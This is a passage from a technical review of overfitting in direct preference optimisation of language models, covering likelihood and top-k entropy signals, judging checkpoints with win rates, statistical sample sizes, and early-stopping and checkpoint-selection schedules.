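In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Shi, Land and colleagues followed individual runs much more closely. They trained two instruction-tuned models from Cohere's Command R family (7 and 35 billion parameters) for one epoch with DPO, IPO or a hinge loss based on SLiC. For each loss, they tried six values of the regularisation coefficient.

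One dataset was a version of UltraFeedback with 62,600 training pairs. The other, a private dataset, had over 100,000 pairs covering conversation in several languages, code, safety, tool use and database queries. With 32 pairs per step, an epoch on UltraFeedback takes about 1,960 steps. The researchers checked each run every 50 steps, which gives about 39 readings in that epoch, compared with four intermediate checkpoints in the Pythia experiment.

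The quality measure compared each model's responses to 433 prompts with those of other models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. A private reward model scored both responses to each prompt, and the *win probability* was $\sigma(r_{\text{model}} - r_{\text{competitor}})$. This is smoother than a win rate because a narrow win counts for less than a clear one. However, it depends on a single reward model, so a policy could appear to improve or decline because of that model's biases.

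The researchers measured likelihood as the average log-probability per token of the stored responses, without dividing by the reference policy's probability. The best models had intermediate values for both the likelihood of preferred responses and the gap between preferred and rejected ones. A quadratic curve in likelihood predicted win probability with 24% less error than a straight line for the 7B model, and 26% less for the 35B model. Win probability also peaked at intermediate likelihood when the researchers compared the models' responses with those of other competitors.

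Larger margins between the two responses didn't produce better models either. With DPO and IPO on UltraFeedback, win probability in the runs with very large margins fell after about 1,000 steps, roughly halfway through the epoch. This is direct evidence against using the margin as a sign of progress. Margins kept growing while quality fell, which fits the first row of the table at the beginning of the section but is also consistent with the other views.

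The learning rate peaked at $5\times10^{-6}$ or $10^{-5}$, at least ten times the rate in the Pythia runs, and fell to a tenth of its peak by the end. If it fell steadily, the learning-rate budget was at least 17 times that of the Pythia runs. Yet the reported decline on UltraFeedback came no earlier in the epoch, which is another reason not to expect the turning point to come at a fixed number of steps or a fixed learning-rate budget.

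Response length doesn't seem to explain these results. The correlation between the likelihood of preferred responses and the length of the models' own responses was −0.11 for the 7B model and 0.20 for the 35B model, and neither was statistically significant.

The researchers also added a likelihood term to DPO, with four different weights at each of three values of β. Where the term hardly changed the likelihood of preferred responses, it also had little effect on quality. Runs with similar likelihoods tended to have similar win-probability curves. This suggests that the term affects quality mainly by changing the likelihood, and that a developer can set the likelihood too high as easily as too low.

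### Questions with one right answer

The best likelihood also depended on the task. Shi and colleagues tested the models on two sets of factual questions, one of 3,610 and the other of 7,993. On both sets, models that gave preferred responses a higher likelihood tended to score better, with no sign that a middling likelihood was best. This matches the tool-use study, where responses also tend to be either right or wrong.

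Part of the effect came from the scoring, which counted the words an answer shared with the reference answer. When asked where Dakar is, a high-likelihood model replied "Senegal" and scored 100%, while a model with a middling likelihood answered correctly in two full sentences and scored 8.7%. When GPT-4o judged correctness instead on one of the question sets, all the scores rose, but the trend remained.

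A developer who tests only factual accuracy might conclude that any loss of likelihood is harmful, while one who tests only open-ended responses would see them improve during the first part of the run. The two would stop at different checkpoints, and each could be right for the task they tested.

### Entropy that rises and then turns down

Since likelihood falls through both the good and the bad part of a run, one needs a statistic that changes direction between them. Shi and colleagues propose the *top-k entropy*, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over its $k$ likeliest next tokens. They used $k = 10$:

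$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{10} p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

The entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability and highest when all ten are equally likely. (Taken literally, the formula has a maximum of $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$, but the paper gives the maximum as 1, so the researchers presumably rescaled it. A threshold from one project may not suit another project's code.)

A small example shows why the entropy might turn. Suppose A is the next token in the preferred response, B and C are the only alternatives, and training keeps lowering the probability of A:

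| | A | B | C | Entropy, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.88 |
| Middle | 40% | 45% | 15% | 1.46 |
| Late | 5% | 85% | 10% | 0.75 |

At first the model strongly favours A. Lowering A's probability makes the alternatives more likely, so the distribution becomes more even and the entropy rises. Once A has fallen well below B, further training concentrates probability on B, and the entropy falls. The likelihood of the preferred token falls in both stages.

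Shi and colleagues argue that the first stage helps because it makes the model's responses more varied, and that the second does harm because the model has begun to favour tokens that people don't like. In their DPO and IPO runs, the entropy often turned at about the same time as the win probability. With the 35B model on the private dataset, the DPO and IPO runs with the sharpest drop in entropy had it after 500 steps, and their win probability fell at the same time. At 32 pairs per step, that is less than 16% of the way through the epoch. This is also evidence that an early decline can happen in a model several times larger than those in the Pythia experiment.

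Another measure of variety gave no such signal. The researchers counted the distinct words and short phrases across responses to different prompts, correcting for length. This count kept rising after quality had begun to fall, so a developer who took it as a sign that training was going well would have missed the decline.

The explanation of the entropy signal fits the third view best, because in it preferred tokens lose so much probability that others overtake them. The squeezing effect, which concentrates probability on a model's most likely continuation, would produce the same curve. But entropy measures only how concentrated the probability is, not whether the favoured token is worse. If B in the example were a better word than A, the entropy would rise and fall in the same way while the response improved.

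### Probability leaving the likeliest tokens

With the hinge loss, entropy gave no warning in the 7B runs on UltraFeedback because it kept rising while quality fell. Shi and colleagues therefore propose a second signal, the *top-k mass*, which is the total probability of the ten most likely tokens. It declined in these runs as probability moved to tokens outside the top ten.

If the combined probability of the ten most likely tokens falls from 98% to 90% at each position, a 100-token response sampled directly from the model's probabilities will contain an average of 10 tokens from outside the top ten, up from 2. These can be odd words or words from another language, and a single one may make the rest of the response worse. Shi and colleagues suggest that quality declined in this way under the hinge loss.

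Their sampling method complicates this explanation. At each position, they sampled only from the most likely tokens that together held 75% of the probability. A token from outside the top ten could therefore appear only where the top ten held less than 75%, so a fall in the top ten's share from 98% to 90% would not have directly affected the responses they judged. Either the share fell much further at some positions, which an average could hide, or the fall accompanied the model's decline without causing it.

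Their hinge loss also differed from the SLiC loss in the Pythia experiment, where SLiC behaved much like DPO. Like the original SLiC, it had no reference policy in its main term, but it compared average log-probabilities per token and required a gap of 1. For two responses of 200 tokens each, that is a gap of 200 between their total log-probabilities. Most pairs would probably never reach it, so they would keep contributing gradients throughout training. The top-k mass may therefore be a sign of trouble with this loss, not with SLiC in general.

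The evidence for this signal is also narrower than for entropy. The researchers saw no fall in top-k mass in further IPO runs on UltraFeedback, or with either model on the private dataset, even though they trained with the hinge loss there too.

### Late alarms and false alarms

Shi and colleagues describe the two signals as strong predictors of declining performance. "Predictor" may be too strong a word, since in their account the entropy usually starts to fall at the same time as quality, not before it. A developer also has to distinguish a real fall from noise. If that takes three lower readings in a row at 50-step intervals, the warning comes 150 steps after the fall begins, or nearly 8% of an epoch on UltraFeedback. This delay matters little if the developer can go back to an earlier checkpoint, but it matters more if the aim is to save computing time.

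It is harder to judge how often entropy would raise a false alarm. Shi and colleagues show curves on which entropy and quality often turn at the same time, but they don't count the runs in which only one of them fell. With the 7B model on the private dataset, entropy later began to rise again and win probability improved with it, so a developer who stopped at the first downturn would have missed the recovery.

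Entropy could also fall during useful training, because a model that learns to answer factual questions correctly should become more certain of its next token. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work where RLHF made models generalise better than supervised fine-tuning did, but made their output much less varied. They also warn against forcing a model to keep a certain level of entropy on every task.

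An alarm's value depends on how often runs get worse, as well as on how well it detects those that do. Suppose the alarm is a downturn in entropy, which occurs in 90% of the runs that get worse and 30% of those that don't. If half of all runs get worse, 75% of alarms are correct. If only one run in ten gets worse, 25% are. The real figures can't be calculated from Shi and colleagues' results. The researchers chose a range of regularisation strengths that produced declines, so the rate in ordinary well-tuned runs may be closer to one in ten.

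Both their models come from one company. They expect other language models to behave the same way because most have a similar architecture, but this is weak support. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B also have similar architectures, yet in the sweep by Mahadik and colleagues the settings that suited one tended not to suit the other. Outsiders can't repeat the whole experiment because the 7B model, the reward model, the 433 prompts and one of the datasets are private.

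UltraFeedback and many models are public, and top-k entropy takes only a few lines of code to record. To measure its false alarms, researchers would need to train many runs with ordinary settings, judge responses at every checkpoint, and fix the rule for an alarm before looking at the results. They could compare that rule with stopping at a fixed KL divergence or after a fixed share of the epoch. Shi and colleagues suggest stopping once entropy falls below a threshold, but they don't propose a value, and their evidence concerns entropy's change of direction. Until someone has measured how often the alarm rule fails, a downturn in entropy is a good reason to judge the model's responses at that checkpoint before deciding whether to end the run.

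## Judging the model's own responses during training

No statistic that training records with little extra computation reliably shows when a model's responses begin to get worse. The alternative is to measure win rate at each checkpoint, but researchers disagree about whether this is practical. Barla and colleagues write that win rate is impossible to monitor during training, and that early stopping is therefore not an option for DPO. Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing DPO checkpoints by a measure other than loss, preferably win rate.

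### Who already does it, and what it costs

Barla and colleagues plot win rate after every epoch, so their word "impossible" is too strong. They probably mean that sampling and judging responses during a training run takes too much compute.

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) saved a checkpoint every 200 steps, used GPT-4 Turbo to judge its responses to 253 validation prompts, and stopped training when the average win rate fell. Part of that average compared each checkpoint with the previous one, which could end training too soon. If one checkpoint beats its predecessor on 60% of prompts and the next does so on 55%, the win rate has fallen but the model is still improving. Comparing every checkpoint against the same response to each prompt avoids this problem.

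Frequent testing is harder to justify when each response takes a lot of work. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes models that complete tasks over many turns. Testing a checkpoint meant running the whole agent on four benchmarks, so the researchers could test only four checkpoints in the supervised stage. Those tests showed that accuracy was still improving at step 1,396 on two of the training sets, although the held-out loss had been rising since step 600. For DPO, they saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and chose among them by accuracy on development tasks rather than by loss.

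*Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) selects checkpoints without generating responses. It picks the one that has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one in the largest share of held-out pairs. This takes little compute, but in the Pythia runs, accuracy on pairs had little or no relation to win rate. A bad choice also affects later stages, because the selected checkpoint becomes the starting point and the reference policy for the next stage.

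### How many prompts one check needs

A check on a few hundred prompts can detect a collapse but may easily miss a moderate decline. Suppose the win rate falls from about 50% to 45%, and each checkpoint answers its own random set of $n$ prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall with the usual 5% significance test, one needs

$$n \approx \frac{2 \times 0.25 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}570$$

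prompts per checkpoint. Here 0.25 is the variance of a single win-or-lose verdict near 50%, 1.96 comes from the significance test and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With 253 prompts, the smallest fall that one could detect equally well is about 12.5 points.

Using the same prompts at every checkpoint helps, because some prompts are easy to win and others hard, and that variation then cancels. Only the prompts whose verdict changes matter. Suppose that, out of 500 prompts, the later checkpoint loses 60 that the earlier one won and wins 40 that the earlier one lost. The win rate has fallen by 20/500, or 4 points. The standard error is

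$$\frac{\sqrt{60 + 40 - (60-40)^2/500}}{500} \approx 0.020,$$

so the 95% interval is about ±3.9 points, and the fall is only just distinguishable from zero. With separate sets of 500 prompts, the interval would have been about ±6.2.

How much this helps depends on how often verdicts change:

| Share of prompts whose verdict changes | Prompts needed to detect a 5-point fall |
|---|---|
| 10% | 310 |
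| 20% | 620 |
| 50% | 1,560 |

The last row describes a case where every verdict is practically random, so reusing prompts gains nothing. Sampling responses randomly makes this case more likely, because the same checkpoint may win a prompt on one attempt and lose it on the next. Always taking the most likely token removes that randomness, but it also hides changes in the less likely responses that users would sometimes see. Judging two or three sampled responses per prompt is better if the budget allows.

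### Why the best checkpoint looks better than it is

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest of several noisy scores favours checkpoints that were lucky. Suppose 12 checkpoints are equally good, all answer the same 500 prompts, and 20% of verdicts differ between any two of them. The highest score will be about 2.3 points above the average by chance.

When each check uses only a few questions, the choice of checkpoint can depend almost entirely on luck. *Compositional RL* (2026), which trained models by online reinforcement learning, scored the policy on 16 questions every 3 steps and stopped after 25 checks without improvement. If the true accuracy is 50%, each score has a standard error of 12.5 points, and the best of 25 equally good checkpoints would appear about 25 points better than it is. The paper then tested the selected checkpoint on the full test set, which makes the reported score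 trustworthy but doesn't make the selection less random.

Scoring the chosen checkpoint on a second set of prompts, not used to choose it, gives an unbiased estimate of its performance. Barla and colleagues reported each method at its best epoch, but they used the same AlpacaEval 2 prompts to choose that epoch and to score it, so those scores are probably somewhat too high.

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured how much choosing a checkpoint carefully improves accuracy. They chose a checkpoint from each of 60 completed runs on mathematics by its accuracy on validation questions, then tested it on separate questions. Increasing the validation set from 32 to about 310 examples made the chosen checkpoints 0.32 points more accurate. But with the larger set, they were only 0.01 points more accurate than the final checkpoints,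 with an interval from −0.33 to +0.35. Checkpoints chosen by validation loss were 0.70 points less accurate than the final ones.

Checkpoint selection is unlikely to gain much when a run is healthy. In these supervised runs, the typical gap between the best and worst checkpoints was only a few points. Selection could recover far more in a DPO run that loses ten points after its peak, and a check of the same size would find that peak more easily. Including the final checkpoint in the confirmation test is still sensible, because the selected one may be no better.

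### When the judge is biased

A judge's bias does little harm if it shifts every checkpoint's score equally, but it is dangerous if its effect grows as the model changes. Judges' preference for long responses is one such bias, because DPO often makes responses longer as training continues. The win rate could therefore hold steady or rise while the responses get worse, and the warning would come late or not at all.

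*Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) compares each model with its starting model on the 805 AlpacaEval 2 questions and reports the length-controlled win rate, a common correction for response length. This correction can matter a lot, as the MixDPO results showed, but it doesn't remove other biases, such as a preference for confident wording or a particular layout. To offset judges' bias towards one position, one can ask for a verdict with the responses in each order and count contradictory verdicts as a tie.

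Random errors by the judge make real differences look smaller. If a judge gives the wrong verdict 20% of the time, a true fall of 5 points appears as a fall of 3. Detecting the fall with independent samples then takes about 4,400 prompts per checkpoint instead of 1,570. A better judge may therefore be a better use of money than more prompts.

A judge of open-ended responses cannot replace tests of specific abilities. Some of the tool-use models in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* lost abilities in particular areas. A developer watching a single overall score might have missed these losses or noticed them late. The 2025 study of maximum marginal likelihood also reports general ability at the checkpoint with the highest win rate, and vice versa, because the best checkpoint for one may not be the best for the other.

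### How often to check

In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied how often to evaluate by simulating jobs on a shared computing cluster, without training any real models. In the main experiments, 80% of the simulated jobs were online RLHF. In 60% of these, quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell by 10 to 30 points on a 100-point scale. In the others, it kept rising. The EvalStop method ends a job after its score falls twice in a row and keeps the best checkpoint.

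With a check after every 15% of training, 98.3% of the jobs it stopped were in the declining group. It caught 99.3% of that group and stopped 1.5% of the healthy RLHF jobs. The saving depended heavily on the interval:

| Interval between checks, as a share of training | Planned computing time saved |
|---|---|
| 5% | 24.1% |
| 10% | 14.8% |
| 15% | 9.9% |
| 20% | 4.8% |
| 30% | 0.7% |

At 30% there is hardly time for two falls before a job ends, so the rule saves almost nothing.

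The 24% saving at the 5% interval looks too high. Ending every declining job exactly at its peak would have saved only about 21%, because 60% of RLHF jobs declined, and those jobs had on average 35% of their training left when they peaked. The higher figure suggests that, with frequent checks, EvalStop also ended some healthy jobs or ended declining ones before they peaked. Zhang and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for that interval.

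They tested the effect of noise at the 15% interval. When scores had a standard deviation of 5 points, as a win rate measured on 100 prompts would, the share of stopped jobs that were really declining fell to 91%, and the rule stopped 7% of the healthy RLHF jobs. At 12 points, the figures were 81% and 14%.

Real runs that level off would probably cause more false alarms than these healthy jobs, whose quality kept rising. If three checkpoints are equally good and the errors in their scores are independent, the scores will be in descending order one time in six. Over six checks on a plateau, the chance of at least two falls in a row is 52%, and over twelve checks it is 85%. Stopping on a plateau does little harm if quality would never have risen again, but two consecutive falls of any size are poor evidence of decline.

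The simulation is also little help in deciding when to check a DPO run, because its DPO jobs never declined and its RLHF jobs peaked in the second half of training. A run that may peak in the first quarter needs much earlier checks.

### An example schedule for one epoch

Suppose a developer has 60,000 preference pairs and trains with 128 pairs per step, so an epoch takes 469 steps and the first quarter ends at about step 117. The following schedule is an illustration based on the calculations above, not a tested protocol:

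| When | What to measure | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Every 10 steps | Loss, margin, log-ratios, top-k entropy and top-k mass | Almost free |
| At the start, then every 20 steps up to step 120 | Win rate, KL divergence and response length on 500 fixed prompts | 3,500 responses |
| Steps 180, 240, 300, 360, 420 and 469 | The same measurements on the same prompts | 3,000 responses |
| At the start and at steps 60, 120, 240, 360 and 469 | Three ability tests with 200 questions each | 3,600 short answers |
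| Before stopping, or at the end | Best and latest checkpoints on 1,000 new prompts | 2,000 responses |

In total, the developer generates 8,500 responses for judging, and the judge gives 17,000 verdicts if it sees every comparison in both orders. One epoch of training processes 120,000 stored responses. Generating a token takes roughly a quarter of the arithmetic that DPO needs to train on one, so if the responses are of similar length, generation adds less than 2% to the arithmetic of training. It will add a larger share of the time, because generating text token by token uses the hardware less efficiently, and running the judge adds more. Monitoring is still practical for ordinary single-turn responses, but it might not be for an agent that needs several minutes per task.

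The developer can estimate the KL divergence from the same 500 responses by computing their log-probabilities under the reference policy and averaging the log-ratios. If KL has more than doubled since the last check, or the statistics that take little compute change abruptly, it makes sense to judge a checkpoint from between the two checks. A jump in response length is a reason to distrust a rising win rate. The ability tests, at 200 questions each, have an uncertainty of about ±7 points when accuracy is near 50%, so they can detect a collapse but not a small loss.

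At each check, the developer compares the current checkpoint with the best one so far on the same prompts. A fall counts only if the 95% interval for the change in score is entirely below zero. If 100 of 500 verdicts change, that requires a fall of about 4 points. Two such falls in a row are a reason to suspect a decline, but they are not independent evidence, because a lucky high score for the best checkpoint would make both later ones look worse. The developer should therefore compare the best and latest checkpoints on the 1,000 new prompts, and stop training only if the fall appears there too. If 20% of those verdicts change, the 95% interval for this comparison is about ±2.8 points.

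If quality peaks at step 120 and falls clearly at steps 180 and 240, the run ends at step 240, which saves 229 steps, almost half the epoch. In a run with a long warm-up, the dense checks should begin later because the policy changes little at first. A developer comparing several settings can use the early checks to drop the weakest runs, as the Qwen3 sweep suggests.

### Stopping a run and keeping an earlier checkpoint

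Ending a run early saves computing time, but recovering lost quality requires returning to an earlier checkpoint. A developer can do this just as well after the run finishes, as long as the checkpoint still exists. The 7B run at Cohere recovered after a downturn, so a developer who had saved checkpoints and let it continue would have lost nothing. When computing time costs little compared with the value of a better model, it is safer to finish the epoch and then choose a checkpoint.

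Training software can also delete saved checkpoints too early. *StageWell* (2026), a project on supportive dialogue in Chinese, saved a DPO checkpoint every 20 steps and preferred the one with the best evaluation score if the loss kept falling but the score stopped improving. However, it kept at most ten checkpoints. If the software deleted the oldest first, as such software often does, only checkpoints from the last 200 steps remained. In the example schedule, this would have deleted the best checkpoint if the score peaked in the first half of the epoch. Keeping a copy of an 8-billion-parameter model every 20 steps would take about 370 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which is usually cheaper than repeating the run.

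Yin, Liu and Qi (2026), in *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?*, treat the two decisions separately for systems that repeatedly rewrite their own prompts or instructions. Each round compares a new version with the current one on the same questions. Their method keeps a running score that rises with evidence that another round would gain less than one percentage point. With one choice of settings, the method multiplies the score by 1.202 for each question that only the current version answers correctly, by 0.802 for each that only the new version answers correctly, and by 1.002 for each where the result is unchanged. The system stops when the score reaches 20.

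For the earlier example with 60 lost, 40 won and 400 unchanged prompts, the score is $1.202^{60} \times 0.802^{40} \times 1.002^{400} \approx 20.3$, just high enough to stop. A more cautious version averages the scores from three settings and gives about 11, which is too low to stop. Unlike an ordinary significance test, this rule allows for repeated checks. If every round still gained a point, a false alarm would take at least 20 rounds on average.

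The method starts a new score at every round, so it can detect a later stall even after large early gains. When it stops, it takes the starting round with the highest score as its estimate of when useful improvement ended, and returns the version from just before that round. On SearchQA, a question-answering benchmark, it stopped after 4 of 40 rounds and returned the version from round 1. That version answered 82.4% of new questions correctly, compared with 82.0% for the version selected by the full run, and the shorter run used 91.6% fewer tokens.

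Yin and colleagues did not test this method on preference training, but a developer could apply it to successive DPO checkpoints that answer the same prompts. It would stop a run that had levelled off as well as one that was getting worse, so it is better suited to saving computing time than to finding the best checkpoint.

An intermediate checkpoint may also be worse than the best model that the same amount of data can produce. Many runs lower the learning rate towards zero by the end, and a checkpoint from step 120 was saved before those final small updates. If step 120 looks best, a new run that lowers its learning rate towards zero by step 120 might do better. Its responses would need to be judged too, on prompts that weren't used to choose step 120.
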